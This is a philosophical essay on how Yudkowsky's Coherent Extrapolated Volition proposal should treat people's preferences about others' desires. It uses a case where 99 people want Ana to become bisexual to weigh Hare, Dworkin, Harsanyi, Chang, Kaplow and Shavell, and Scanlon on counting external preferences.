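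If this argument is good, though, the procedure doesn't need to include it. If the AI extrapolated Ana alone, she could think of the argument, accept it, and have the AI consult other people on her behalf. If the argument is bad, she could reject it, whereas a collective procedure would commit her to it anyway. A defender of the collective procedure could reply that Ana's flaws might prevent her from understanding the argument. But it is short and fairly simple, and a mind too damaged to follow it would be a doubtful starting point for any extrapolation.

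The people being extrapolated together must also be answering the same question. They plausibly are when the question is whether cruelty is bad, but this is less plausible when it is whom Ana should desire, since Ben may have worked out only what suits him. Ana would learn most from people who were once much like her and whose attractions later widened, and from people who tried to change and wished they hadn't.

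Even on a shared question, calculators that copy one another provide little more evidence than one. If a thousand people hold Ben's ideal because they all admired the same writer, Ana learns roughly as much from them as she would from one of that writer's readers. Growing up together gives people many more chances to copy one another. The argument from evidence therefore fits poorly with this part of CEV, and would favour extrapolating people separately first and then comparing the results.

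Yudkowsky strongly disliked giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because it would take influence away from everyone else. He added that if the best people alive are not good enough, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and then it may as well extrapolate everyone.

### The order of arguments and encounters

A person's final values may depend on what she hears first. Suppose Ana's extrapolation is run twice, with the same arguments available to her each time. In the first run, she meets Ben early and finds him persuasive. She makes friends among people who agree with him, often hears their case and rarely hears it criticized, and comes to want what they want. In the second run, she first befriends someone who thinks nobody owes anyone an explanation of their attractions, and when she later meets Ben, she finds him tiresome.

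Interaction makes the problem worse than it is for someone reflecting alone. Ana's new beliefs change what she tells other people, which changes how they reply to her, so small differences at the start can spread through a whole population. The designers' assumptions can also affect the result. If they think everyone is bisexual underneath, they may build a model of social life in which people drift toward bisexuality, and then treat that drift as a discovery.

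Yudkowsky accepted that small things can have large effects. He replied that the AI should explore the different possibilities, measure their spread, keep options open where they don't converge, and never force an answer. He also thought that predicting a population might be easier than predicting a person. An AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something without knowing which people would.

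This is a good reply to the worry that an AI will make Ana bisexual because of a chance meeting in a simulation. If the runs give different results, the AI leaves her attractions alone. But the reply doesn't establish what Ana would want after ideal reflection, and anyone who gives it seems to concede that there may be no answer. Population figures don't help with that either, because even if we knew that 80% of people would widen their attractions, we wouldn't know which group Ana belongs to.

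Yudkowsky also allowed that if one plausible way of extrapolating people gave no coherent result, the AI might extrapolate further or try another order of evaluation. He wanted to keep the number of alternatives very small and to have a Last Judge check the result. Limiting the alternatives is important because a search for agreement may favour procedures in which people put more pressure on one another.

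### Agreement and conformity

People who spend decades together may agree because they have persuaded one another, or because some of them got tired of being the odd one out. CEV is meant to find agreement, but the two kinds can look the same at the end. This is especially serious for Ana, because years of disapproval may wear her down until she gives up her view, and the rules that protect a determined minority would then no longer help her.

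Ana's filter offers some protection. If she were well informed, she would know why she had given in, and she might refuse to include a desire that came from fear of being left out. But how much the filter protects her depends on when the AI consults her. Before those years with Ben's friends, she would probably reject a change produced by pressure, but afterwards she might see the same change as growing up. Yudkowsky says the AI settles which desires belong in someone's volition before asking what that volition favours, but he doesn't say whether it does this before or after people have grown up together.

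One possible test is to run the extrapolation several times, keeping Ben's arguments the same and changing how many people share his wish. If Ana comes to agree with Ben whether she hears the case from one friend or from everyone in town, the arguments probably persuaded her. If she agrees only when nearly everyone around her does, conformity is the better explanation. The test isn't perfect, since a crowd also brings more examples and experiences, but it would give the AI some grounds for deciding which social influences to leave out.

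### Whether extrapolation drives people apart

Armstrong raises nearly the opposite worry in the forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*. He asks us to picture a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. We can infer very little from their beliefs about whether they are rude or kind from day to day. We can infer more about how they vote and which charities they support, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Armstrong thinks each one's paradise would almost always be hell for the others.

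Ben and Ana could fit this pattern. Ben may be charming to Ana's boyfriends, and he and Ana may agree about nearly everything that comes up between friends. He might say that everyone should be bisexual only when someone asks him what humanity should ideally be like. Armstrong thought that wishes about the people we want to be would come mostly from such remote ideals, so the more an AI extrapolated people, the harder they would find it to agree. In his view, having them grow up together would only hide the difficulty. He was no admirer of CEV, but suggested that it would work better if it first found what people agree on and then extrapolated that.

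Some who replied to Armstrong thought the divergence came from letting people fantasize. One proposed that the AI should mostly extrapolate how people would respond to specific situations they were living through, rather than to abstract statements. Ben would then have to consider an actual Ana, who loves a man and likes her life, and he might become less eager to change her. Another commenter expected people to compromise on shared goals rather than try to defeat one another, and thought extrapolating them first would make this easier because cooperation has tended to grow over time.

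A further comment in the discussion was that social life can quickly make people act alike, but their values converge much more slowly, if at all. Ana and Ben might be polite to each other for fifty years without either changing their values. An AI that looked only at their behaviour would wrongly conclude that they agreed.

One commenter drafted an alternative in which an AI would act only on wishes shared by a group's present and idealized selves. It also could not alter anyone's mind in ways that person didn't want. Ana's present contentment would then protect her even if her extrapolated self came to agree with Ben. The drawback is that people's present views could block improvements they would welcome after more thought.

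Armstrong's suggestion has a similar problem, because the things people agree on today include wishes about one another. Yudkowsky remarks that in the America of 1800, even most abolitionists would have been repelled by marriages between black and white people. An AI that first identified what Americans of that time agreed on, and then extrapolated it, would have started from a widely shared wish about whom other people should love. Starting from present agreement is safer for Ana only if most people around her already think that her desires are her own business.

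## The view that every preference counts, whoever it is about

Suppose Ana and Ben have both finished reflecting and neither has changed their mind. The simplest way to combine their wants is to add up everyone's preferences by strength, including Ben's wish about Ana, and choose the outcome with the larger total. Philosophers call this preference utilitarianism.

This may sound hard on Ana, but it rests on the widely shared idea that everybody's wishes deserve equal weight.

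### Hare's argument for equal weight

The British philosopher R. M. Hare defended a view of this kind in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He held that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to apply it to every situation of the same kind, whichever role she would have in it. To decide what to do about Ana, we should therefore imagine living through the situation as Ana, then as Ben, then as each of the other people it affects. Each time, we set our own desires aside and take on that person's, including, in Ben's case, his wish about Ana. We should then do what we would want, all in all, if we had to live all of these lives.

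Hare treated an ideal as a kind of desire, and he thought it made no difference who held it. The person making the decision adds her own ideals to the total with everyone else's and gives them no extra weight. This limits Ana's allies as well as Ben's. An AI designer who believes that people should leave one another's desires alone also has an ideal, and Hare's method counts it only as one person's desire.

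Hare counted the desires people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused, which are close to extrapolated volitions. But his argument may not cover wishes like Ben's, which are ideals about how people should be. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a summary of part of a book by Hare's son, reports that Hare admitted he could not accommodate ideals within his theory. It also reports that the philosopher Gibbard thinks Hare's proof of utilitarianism fails for preferences of this kind. If Gibbard is right, someone who wants to count Ben's wish needs a further argument.

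### What we lose by excluding preferences

A further argument is that anyone who leaves out Ben's wish replaces his judgement with her own. The legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell (2003) argue in *Fairness Versus Welfare* that governments should choose policies entirely by their effects on people's well-being. They count anything a person values as part of her well-being, including her feelings for others, and they deny that an analyst may decide what other people should value. Ben values a world in which everyone can love people of any sex. An analyst who thinks this is a silly or intrusive thing to value may well be right, but on their view she should not leave it out for that reason.

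Wishes about other people are often as sincere as wishes about oneself, and sometimes stronger. A father may care more about his daughter's recovery from addiction than about anything that could happen to him. If we leave all such wishes out of the total, we find what would suit people who care only about themselves, and few people are like that.

The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, argued that a liberal theory should leave out external preferences, such as a racist's wish that members of another race have less. In a reply, *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) asked what "external" covers. If it covers any preference about other people, it includes the enjoyment of conversation and companionship, love for one's children, concern for people in distress, and the disapproval that deters many people from behaving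 badly. If it covers only some of these, someone has to choose which, and they asked who that would be and by what criteria.

A narrower rule that excluded only wishes about what another person desires would avoid some of these problems. People could still count their enjoyment of company and their hope that a sick friend recovers. But the rule would exclude both the father's wish that his daughter stop craving a drug and Ben's wish about Ana. The two wishes have the same form, and Ben may be as fond of Ana as the father is of his daughter. Anyone who wants to keep the father's wish but exclude Ben's needs some other reason, such as the harm the drug does or the daughter's own wish to be rid of the craving.

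Kaplow and Shavell also noticed that ignoring a preference can help the person satisfy it. If we refuse to count a sadist's enjoyment, we will judge him to be worse off than he is. A theory that gives more to people who are badly off may then award him extra resources, which he may spend on sadism. Similarly, an AI that ignored Ben's delight at his friends' becoming bisexual might conclude that he was badly off and give him money, which he could use to promote his ideal. This is a problem only for theories that base people's shares on how well off they are, but many theories do this.

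### What Ben wants and what is good for him

We can rank the worlds Ben might live in by how much he would prefer each after reflection, or by how good each would be for him. The two rankings would match if Ben were completely selfish. They differ because he prefers a world in which Ana is bisexual to an otherwise identical world in which she isn't, even if he will never meet her or hear of her.

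Overvold's test gives a theory of what is good for people a reason to leave out Ben's wish about Ana, but a theory built on wants has no such reason. Ben's wish to live by the sea and his wish about Ana both show which worlds he prefers, and he may hold them equally firmly. Counting only the first requires a standard that doesn't come from his wants.

Extrapolated volition belongs with wants, so a theory that starts from everyone's extrapolated volition has no ready place to draw a line around Ana.

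We could switch to a theory of what is good for people, but then we would sometimes have to override Ana as well. Suppose that, after full reflection, she would rather an AI spent its money on curing a disease she will never catch than on a holiday for her. An AI that cared only about her welfare would book the holiday. Ana could fairly complain that it had acted on its designers' idea of what was good for her instead of her own decent wants.

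A defender of the sum also has to say whether a wish counts when its holder never learns what happened. Hare thought it does, and held that breaking a promise made to a dying man harms the man's interests. By that standard, the wishes of strangers on another continent who hold Ben's ideal count in full against Ana, even though they will never know she exists. Counting only felt satisfaction would exclude those wishes, but it would also exclude many that people care about deeply, such as the wish that one's children do well after one's death.

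Counting every preference can also make satisfaction impossible to calculate. Suppose Ana and her boyfriend each have 10 units of satisfaction from their own affairs, plus half of the other's total. Each total is then 20, because 20 is 10 plus half of 20. If each instead adds all of the other's total, there is no solution, since each total would have to be 10 larger than the other. Ben's wish doesn't create this circularity, because it is about Ana's attractions, not her satisfaction. But a defender who fixes the problem by ignoring very devoted couples' wishes for each other's satisfaction has started to exclude preferences about other people.

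### Ninety-nine against fifty

In a hypothetical population of 100 people, Ana values keeping her orientation at 50 units, and each of the 99 others values her being bisexual at 1 unit. The choice affects no other preferences. The total is 50 if Ana stays as she is and 99 if she becomes bisexual. An AI that followed the rule would therefore change Ana, even though she cares fifty times as much as anyone else.

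She would have won against 49 people and tied with 50. Against 99, she loses if their average strength of feeling is above about 0.51 units.

Sen and Williams, who edited the volume containing Hare's essay, objected that individual people matter no more in a total of this kind than individual petrol tanks do in an analysis of a country's petrol consumption. They pointed out that even if a thing matters only when somebody wants it, its importance need not depend on how strongly people want it. We could then give Ana's wish about herself more weight than an equally strong wish that someone else has about her.

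Sen and Williams acknowledged that this creates a difficulty, because Ana's wish could keep its great importance however faint it became and then lose all of it the moment she stopped caring. A defender of the sum also objects that the extra weight must come from somebody's view about which wishes matter most, and Ben never agreed to that view.

Chang raised a different objection. He allowed that a utilitarian can, without contradicting herself, count wishes based on views she rejects, but he thought this made her partly a pollster, carrying out other people's moral opinions because they are popular, even when she thinks them unsound. Suppose the AI examined Ben's reasons and concluded that an ability to love people of any sex was no better than Ana's present attractions. It would still have to change Ana, because 99 people believed otherwise. The defender can answer that the AI need not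 endorse a preference to satisfy it, just as it could satisfy a preference for jazz. But someone who likes jazz is not usually claiming that everyone should, and Ben's wish may rest entirely on such a claim.

### Hare's fanatic

In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, Hare (1963) discussed people who trample on others' interests in pursuit of an ideal, with a fascist as his main example. In the later essay, he accepted that his theory would require us to satisfy a Nazi's desire to have no Jews around if that desire were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused, but said that nobody is ever likely to meet a fanatic with desires that strong.

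He gave a similar answer about sadists. A victim's suffering is usually more intense than the sadist's pleasure, people can often give the sadist a substitute pleasure or even cure him, and letting him act on his desire has enormous side effects.

Hare's answer to critics who still find the theory monstrous in imaginary cases was that ordinary moral intuitions have no authority there. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life, people need fairly general principles that they would feel great repugnance at breaking. They choose these principles by a slower kind of thinking that uses full information and weighs everyone's desires, and they should weight each possible case by how likely it is to arise. "Do not change people's desires against their will" would probably do very well as an everyday principle. Someone brought up on it would be horrified by what the sum does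 to Ana. Hare would say that it is good for them to feel this horror, but that it is poor evidence about an extraordinary case.

Chang answered that the case doesn't depend on extraordinary desires. Whatever the strength of each Nazi's wish, we can increase the number of Nazis and reduce the number of victims until the total favours persecution. Ana's case works the same way. None of the 99 is a fanatic, and Ben need not feel strongly about her. Hare's first point about the sadist applies to each of them individually, since Ana's loss is far greater than Ben's gain, but not to all 99 together.

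Chang also gave more ordinary examples, such as laws that discriminate against homosexuals and immigration restrictions that satisfy xenophobic wishes. In close cases, counting those wishes might tip the balance. His other objection was that Hare shows only that our intuitions about strange cases might be wrong. We still have to find out whether they are, and someone who thinks the matter over at leisure may still believe that the source of a preference matters as well as its strength.

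The two levels give Ana even less protection from an AI. Hare thought people need everyday principles because they lack time and information and deceive themselves in their own favour. He contrasted them with an archangel who has none of these weaknesses and can work out the right answer case by case. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal is much closer to the archangel than to us. If it knew all the preferences involved, Hare's reason for following the everyday principle would mostly disappear, and the AI would add those preferences up instead.

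### Replies that depend on the facts

Defenders of the sum have several other things to say on Ana's behalf, and most of them are predictions about what real people want.

Defenders of this view can say first that the figures are unrealistic. Hardly anyone cares much about a stranger's sexual orientation, and most people care a great deal about their own. If the 99 cared at a strength of 0.1 each, their preferences would total 9.9 units against Ana's 50. Some of the 99 would also take her side. If 60 people wanted her to be bisexual and 39 wanted her left alone, at 1 unit each, she would win by 89 to 60. A rule that ignored all wishes about other people would discard those 39 units of support.

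This helps more in a village than across the whole world. If eight billion people each cared by a hundred-millionth of a unit, their preferences would add up to 80 units. Nobody knows how to measure preferences that finely, so a small error in the average could decide what happens to Ana.

Another reply is that informed people would care less about such things, although a benevolent wish like Ben's may survive any amount of information. Kaplow and Shavell similarly suggested that people may lose objectionable preferences over time if policy goes against them now. Chang objected that we should oppose genocide even if the majority's hatred could never change, and that the wrongness of genocide shouldn't depend on whether the hatred could change. Similarly, if the best reason to leave Ana alone is that Ben might get over his wish, she has no protection from people who would never give up theirs.

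The strongest reply is that a general practice of overriding people would be very harmful. If an AI rewrote one person's desires to please the rest, everyone would have reason to fear being next, and people might hide what they wanted. Suppose this fear takes 1 unit from each of the 100 people. The total is then 150 for leaving Ana alone and 99 for changing her. Secrecy would not remove the harm on Hare's view, because he thought that people who very much want not to be cheated are harmed by cheating they never discover. Most people presumably want very much not to live under a procedure that might secretly alter them.

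That wish counts only as much as people feel it. If the AI credibly promised that Ana would be the only one, or if the others admired Ben's ideal so much that they didn't mind the risk, the wish would count for less and she could lose again. Whether her contentment afterwards would excuse the change is a separate question.

### Replies that depend on principle

If we assume the figures are right, we can defend or avoid the result only by arguing about principle. A defender may accept the result on the grounds that 99 people have a sincere wish, Ana's 50 units have been counted in full, and it would be unfair to give the others' wishes no weight because we find them nosy. Critics reply that counting such wishes amounts to double counting.

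She could also keep every preference but give up the plain sum. Kaplow and Shavell insist that policy should depend only on people's well-being, but they leave open how to combine different people's well-being. A rule could therefore give priority to people who stand to lose a lot. If we squared each loss before adding, the total would be 2,500 for changing Ana and 99 for leaving her alone. This takes Ana's situation seriously without calling Ben's wish illegitimate, though she would still lose if there were more than 2,500 others.

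Kaplow and Shavell's best-known argument is that when everyone is in the same position, a principle of fairness that recommends anything other than what is best for people's well-being must make everyone worse off. Suppose each of the 100 people values her own orientation at 50 units and the bisexuality of each of the other 99 at 1 unit, and the AI must change either all of them or none. If it changes everyone, each person loses 50 units and gains 99. A principle that protected each person's orientation would therefore leave everyone with 49 units less of what they want.

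Chang replied that a theory of fairness can make an exception when everybody prefers the alternative, so its protections apply only when somebody wants to invoke them. The 100 people could then all change. Kaplow and Shavell object that tiny differences would have large effects under such a rule. If one person valued her own orientation at 99.01 units, the change would leave her a hundredth of a unit worse off, and her objection could deny 99 people something they wanted very much.

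This uncomfortable result gives some reason to count outside preferences when nearly everyone shares them and nearly everyone gains. But Ana loses 50 units and gets nothing back, because she has no wishes about the other 99.

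## The view that preferences about other people should be left out

John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) implies that Ben's feelings about Ana's desires do not belong on the same scale as her own. Mill described a religious bigot who, when accused of ignoring other people's religious feelings, retorts that they ignore his by persisting in their "abominable worship". Mill answered that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone who is offended that he holds it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it.

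If Mill is right, the wishes of the 99 people who would outvote Ana carry no weight against hers. But his comparison works only for people who already agree about who owns the purse. We ignore the thief's desire, however strong, because the purse isn't his. Ben can say that he and Ana are arguing about whether her attractions belong to her in this way.

Mill argued that a person has much the largest interest in her own life and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He thought majorities were fairly reliable about how a practice would affect themselves, but as likely to be wrong as right about what is good for someone else. These reasons would be weaker if an AI knew Ana thoroughly and had measured how much everybody cared. Mill was also writing about law and social punishment, not about how to add up people's preferences. He would have accepted Ben arguing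 with Ana, and even pressing unwanted advice on her, as long as she remained the final judge.

### Dworkin's argument from equality

Ronald Dworkin offered a reason for leaving these preferences out that doesn't depend on who owns what. His 1976 essay on law schools in The New York Review of Books discussed the University of Texas, which had rejected a black applicant named Sweatt in 1945 because state law reserved the school for whites. Dworkin asked what would be wrong with this policy if it made the community better off overall. Officials might have argued, for example, that commercial firms in Texas would lose business if they hired black lawyers, or that alumni would stop giving money.

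Dworkin's answer starts from a right to "treatment as an equal", meaning the same concern and respect as anyone else, though not always the same share. Suppose a disease is killing one child but only making her brother uncomfortable. A parent who flips a coin to decide who gets the last dose of medicine gives them equal chances but doesn't show them equal concern.

Adding up preferences seems to respect this right, since nobody's taste counts for more because officials admire it. If a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre, it builds whichever people want more, allowing for how strongly they want it.

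Dworkin thought this appearance was deceptive. A personal preference is about which goods or opportunities one has oneself, while an external preference is about which ones other people have. A white applicant might favour segregation because it improves his chances of a place, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. If the total includes external preferences, a person's chances depend on what other people think of her and her way of life, as well as on what they want for themselves.

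Dworkin argued that utilitarians should ignore external preferences, which may be political, moralistic or altruistic. Racists have a political preference when they want scarce medicine to go to a white patient who needs it less than a black patient does. People who oppose the theatre because they think it immoral have a moralistic one, and people who never swim but want a pool because they admire athletes have an altruistic one. A majority's wish to repress homosexuality is also external, so it would not count, however strong it was. A majority's wish that Ana be bisexual would not count either, so she wins by 50 to 0.

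The rule has to exclude such wishes completely. Chang observes that if we only discounted them, a large enough group could still prevail. At a tenth of their strength, the wishes of 501 people would outweigh Ana's.

### What the total counts twice

Suppose six people want to swim and eight want to go to the theatre, all equally strongly, so the theatre wins. Then we add three people who will never use either building but want, just as strongly, for the swimmers to have their pool. Now the pool wins by nine to eight, although only six people will ever swim in it.

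Dworkin called including preferences about other people a form of double counting, because a swimmer benefits from his own preference and also from someone else's preference that he get what he wants. Each person still has only one vote, but the swimmer's chance to swim is counted twice.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart therefore reversed the charge, arguing that leaving external preferences out was "undercounting". The town has seventeen people, and the total includes one preference from each. Leaving out the three admirers' wishes would mean counting nothing from them, which seems inconsistent with showing them equal concern.

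Hart's objection is even stronger in Ben's case. Ana wants the opposite of what Ben wants, so including his wish doesn't count any of hers twice. It doesn't count Ben twice either. He also has wishes about his own life, but Ana has many wishes too, and nobody thinks that including them all counts her many times over.

The charge of multiple counting is true of Ana and her boyfriend, who each gain satisfaction from the other's. Their own affairs supply only 20 units, but their totals come to 40 because each person's satisfaction is counted again as part of the other's. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng recommended leaving concern for other people's welfare out of social evaluation to avoid this. Ben's wish isn't about Ana's satisfaction, so it doesn't inflate the total in this way.

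*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), published in the journal *Utilitas*, objects to the morality of the procedure rather than its arithmetic. In its example, utilitarians give double value to the preference of someone called Sarah. The objection is that they are being morally inconsistent, and the effect on the total is a further question. This is a better charge than miscounting, but it is hard to bring against someone who counts Ben's wish at 1 and Ana's at 50, because she has measured both by strength and favoured neither person.

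Dworkin later said he used the phrase "double-counting" to "summarize the argument, not to make it". Chang thinks the phrase begs the question, because it seems accurate only to people who already have some other reason to ignore external preferences. The underlying complaint is that people should not lose out because others think little of them. Ana can fairly make this complaint against people who despise her, but it is less clear that she can make it against Ben if he likes and respects her and merely wishes she had one more capacity.

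### Preferences that deny equal weight

In his later version of the argument, Dworkin imagined a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled and Jews fewer, just because of who they are. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences count equally, so she must regard the Nazi's theory of justice as false. Dworkin argued that she therefore can't be neutral about the Nazi's preference, though she can be about most others. If she helped to fulfil it, she would be promoting a distribution that is unjust under her own theory.

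*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* questions whether counting the Nazi's preference would involve a contradiction. If his preference prevailed, it would do so on utilitarian grounds, through a procedure that gave everyone's preferences equal weight. He would get what he wanted, but the result would undermine his claim that his theory is true. This may clear the utilitarian of contradiction, but it would do little to help the people the Nazi persecutes.

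Chang also worries that the argument excludes too much. It applies to preferences that come from any moral or political theory that conflicts with utilitarianism, including egalitarian theories such as John Rawls's.

Ben's wish may not conflict with equal weight. He can agree that Ana's preferences matter as much as his own and still wish that she had different ones. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker proposed excluding external preferences only when they deny people's equal worth, and a rule like that would not exclude Ben's wish in that case. Another legal scholar, Larry Alexander, similarly pointed out that someone can believe that heterosexuality is the only proper form of sexuality without believing that gay people have less moral worth. Alexander still considered such a preference immoral in itself, but he needed a reason other than equality.

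### Harsanyi and Goodin on what a total is for

The economist John Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi saw everyone as a member of the same moral community, but held that a malicious person does not belong to it "with his whole personality". We still owe that person food, safety and a fair hearing for his other wants, but have no obligation to satisfy his malicious ones.

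Unlike Dworkin in 1976, Harsanyi at first included altruistic preferences. He thought most people naturally give extra weight to their family and friends, and he treated this as part of their personal preferences. He later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended exclusions of this sort in general, and called the practice "laundering preferences". An official who launders preferences excludes certain classes of desire before adding up the rest. Goodin argued that she need not be putting her own judgement in place of other people's, because the decision to add up preferences already limits which ones we can count. We have some reason for consulting everyone's wants, and if a want is incompatible with that reason, we can exclude it without appealing to an outside standard.

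This answer is good but incomplete, because people have different reasons for adding up preferences. Some utilitarians ask what rules self-interested people would choose if they didn't know their own desires and abilities. Someone in that position might care passionately about how others live, so she would have no obvious reason to agree to a filter on such preferences. Chang prefers to imagine an impartial observer with equal concern for everyone, who might well refuse to help one person control another. Whether Ana is protected depends on which starting point we choose, and Goodin's argument gives us no basis for choosing.

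### Malice, moralism and benevolence

These rules treat Ben differently depending on why he wants Ana to change. A malicious Ben resents her contentment and hopes new desires will upset her life. A moralistic Ben bears her no grudge but thinks attraction to only one sex is a moral failing. A benevolent Ben wants her to have more people to love, for her own sake.

| Rule | Malicious Ben | Moralistic Ben | Benevolent Ben |
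|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin's 1976 rule | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Dworkin's later argument, taken alone | Excluded only if a theory lies behind his malice | Excluded, on Chang's broad reading | Counted, unless his wish rests on a rival theory |
| Harsanyi's original rule | Excluded | Probably excluded, since Harsanyi added up personal and not moral preferences | Counted |
| Harsanyi's later rule | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

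Goodin's defence of filters doesn't settle any of these cases, because he lets what the filter excludes depend on why preferences are being added up.

A rule that sorts wishes by motive gives Ana strange protection. Harsanyi's original rule excludes spiteful wishes, so if 99 people want to change her out of spite, she stays as she is. But if they want the same change because they are fond of her, they outvote her. She would lose 50 units from the change in either case, and she might reasonably care more about keeping her desires than about why other people want to replace them.

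Sorting preferences by motive would also be difficult, since people often mistake their spite for concern. Extrapolation might help. Harsanyi wanted to count only "true" preferences, meaning those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a good state of mind to choose. Some malice would disappear under these conditions, without a rule against it. Benevolent wishes are the most likely to remain, and Harsanyi's original rule allows them.

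### Personal preferences that depend on external ones

Dworkin's 1976 rule gives Ana the most protection, as long as we can tell personal preferences from external ones. The entry *Preference* in the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy gives an easy case. My wish to be rich counts, and so does yours, but my wish that you be poor does not. The entry adds that critics doubt whether there is a clear line between the two kinds.

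Chang points out that Dworkin never defined the "goods" that personal preferences are for. If Ben's satisfaction at Ana's becoming bisexual counts as a good he gets, then his wish is a personal preference, and so is every other external preference. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have had something narrower in mind, perhaps sensory or physical experiences.

Even a narrow definition doesn't fully protect Ana. Suppose that Carla is in love with Ana and wants Ana to desire her. Carla's wish is about what Ana desires, but it is also for something Carla would enjoy herself, and it needn't involve any opinion about how people should live. Dworkin's rule therefore seems to count it. Carla's wish alone makes little difference to the total, but a film star might have a million admirers who each want her to desire them. If each wish had a strength of 1, together they could easily outweigh the star's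 own wishes, even though the rule had excluded all moralists' wishes.

Dworkin worried about preferences that look personal but depend on external ones. A white student who wants white classmates wants their company for himself, but often only because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin called such preferences parasitic on external preferences and thought that no practical test could separate the personal part from the external part. He concluded that where prejudice against a group is widespread, no utilitarian argument for disadvantaging that group can be fair unless it would still succeed without the prejudice.

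This test catches some of the ways Ben might redescribe his wish. He might say that he simply enjoys the company of bisexual people and would like more of it. We would then ask whether he would enjoy it as much if he didn't look down on everyone else. Or suppose everyone in Ana's town shares his view, and local businesses would run more smoothly if she conformed. Dworkin considered a similar argument, that segregated factories might make Texas richer because prejudice made mixed ones inefficient. He rejected it because the extra wealth depended on the prejudice, and a black worker would still lose out because of what others thought of him.

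Applied strictly, however, the test also excludes harmless preferences. Dworkin thought we should ignore an ascetic's wish to have less of something so that others can have more. Chang replies that a planner who followed this advice would see the ascetic's restraint as a distortion and try to make him consume more. The planner would also ignore the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling, and might adopt policies to reduce it. If Ana wanted to become bisexual because it would delight Ben, the test would exclude her wish too, even though the wish is about her own desires.

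Chang's solution is to count people's moral and altruistic views when they shape what people want for their own lives, and to ignore them when they concern how others should live. The ascetic can then go without, and Ana can change for Ben's sake or refuse on principle. Ben can choose to date only bisexual people if exclusive attraction bothers him, but his wish about Ana still doesn't count. This seems clearly better than Dworkin's version, though it doesn't help the film star.

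Votes in a democracy don't show which part of a preference is personal. Dworkin therefore defended rights to certain liberties, including free choice in sexual relations, to block decisions that probably depend on external preferences. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* notes that his argument might justify so many of these rights that the idea of a right would become trivial. An AI that understood people's minds in detail would have less need for such rights, because it could leave out the external part of each preference directly. But it could do this only if the preference had separate parts. The white student's liking for white company may have developed so closely with his contempt that there is no fact about how much he would like that company without the contempt.

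### What happens to kindness

Two patients need the same dose of medicine equally badly. One has twenty devoted relatives who want her to have it, and the other has nobody. If the relatives' wishes count, the second patient loses because nobody loves him. People also tend to sympathize more readily with those who resemble them, so counting kind wishes can disadvantage a minority even without malice or racist theory. This is a good reason to exclude even kind preferences when they would decide who gets something scarce.

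But much of what people value most is something they want for others. When a reader objected that any form of charity must depend on external preferences, Dworkin answered in The New York Review of Books that such preferences are not bad in themselves and that nobody can be a liberal without holding some. He denied only that their popularity could justify a policy. A welfare programme might be justified because it satisfied people's personal preferences better than the alternatives, or because fairness required it, and either justification would be just as good even if most people hated the programme.

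Dworkin used the term "ideal argument" for an appeal to fairness itself, rather than to the number of people who believe in it. His answer allows Ben to make an ideal argument too. Ben can try to show that bisexuality is a better condition, and an official could act on that argument without counting Ben's wish. The rule therefore protects Ana from being changed just because many people want it, but not from an official who finds their ideal convincing. She would then have to argue that the ideal is mistaken, or that even a sound ideal doesn't entitle anyone to change her.

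Dworkin's answer is harder to apply to CEV, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn about rights and fairness from the people who believe in them. People who believe that strangers should have enough to eat, or should be free to love whom they like, have preferences about other people. If the AI removed all such preferences, it would remove most of what people think about justice and would have no independent theory of fairness to use instead. It would also have to ignore the widespread wish that people's desires be left alone, which might have been Ana's best protection. CEV would lose much less if the AI removed only wishes about what another person desires.

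### Respect for autonomous preferences

A rival view gives more weight to how a person came to hold a preference than to whom it is about. It holds that we owe respect to preferences people formed autonomously, through their own thinking and experience, whether personal or external. This view can count a father's hopes for his daughter and give less weight to a taste for white company that someone absorbed from his surroundings without examining it. It also doesn't need a line between personal and external preferences. But if Ben has thought carefully about his ideal, his wish about Ana is as autonomous as her wish to stay the same, and she seems to be back at 50 units against 99.

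She is back in that position only if respecting a preference means adding it to a total. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a reason to doubt that it does in a 1978 essay, which Nino (1992) reprinted in the anthology *Rights*. Scanlon imagined a society in which the majority fervently wants everyone to adopt its religious practices, while the minority is lukewarm about all religion. He held that this difference in fervour does not affect anyone's right to religious freedom. Respecting autonomy means securing the conditions in which people can develop their own aims and shape their own lives according to their preferences. We have no reason to expect that measuring how strongly people currently feel will give those conditions their proper weight.

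Scanlon's approach also helps with the difficulty Sen and Williams raised, that Ana might lose her special protection if she stopped caring about her attractions. On his account, she doesn't have to care intensely to keep it, because the ability to form one's own aims is important for anyone.

A defender of the sum will object that Scanlon is imposing a value on people who may not share it. Scanlon replied that this objection gets its force from the thought that it is offensive to override people's considered preferences in the name of their "true interests". That thought is itself a commitment to autonomy, and it doesn't depend on how many people prefer it.

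According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg also ended up relying on autonomy when he defended excluding moralistic preferences. He argued that laws based on such preferences deprive their victims of autonomy. Changing Ana's desires directly would go further than most such laws, which restrict what people may do but leave them free to want something else. Someone who holds an autonomy-based view can therefore accept Ben's wish as respectable and still object to an AI fulfilling it by altering her. Ben can talk to Ana, and if she changes her mind after thinking it over, he gets what he wanted without any loss of her autonomy.

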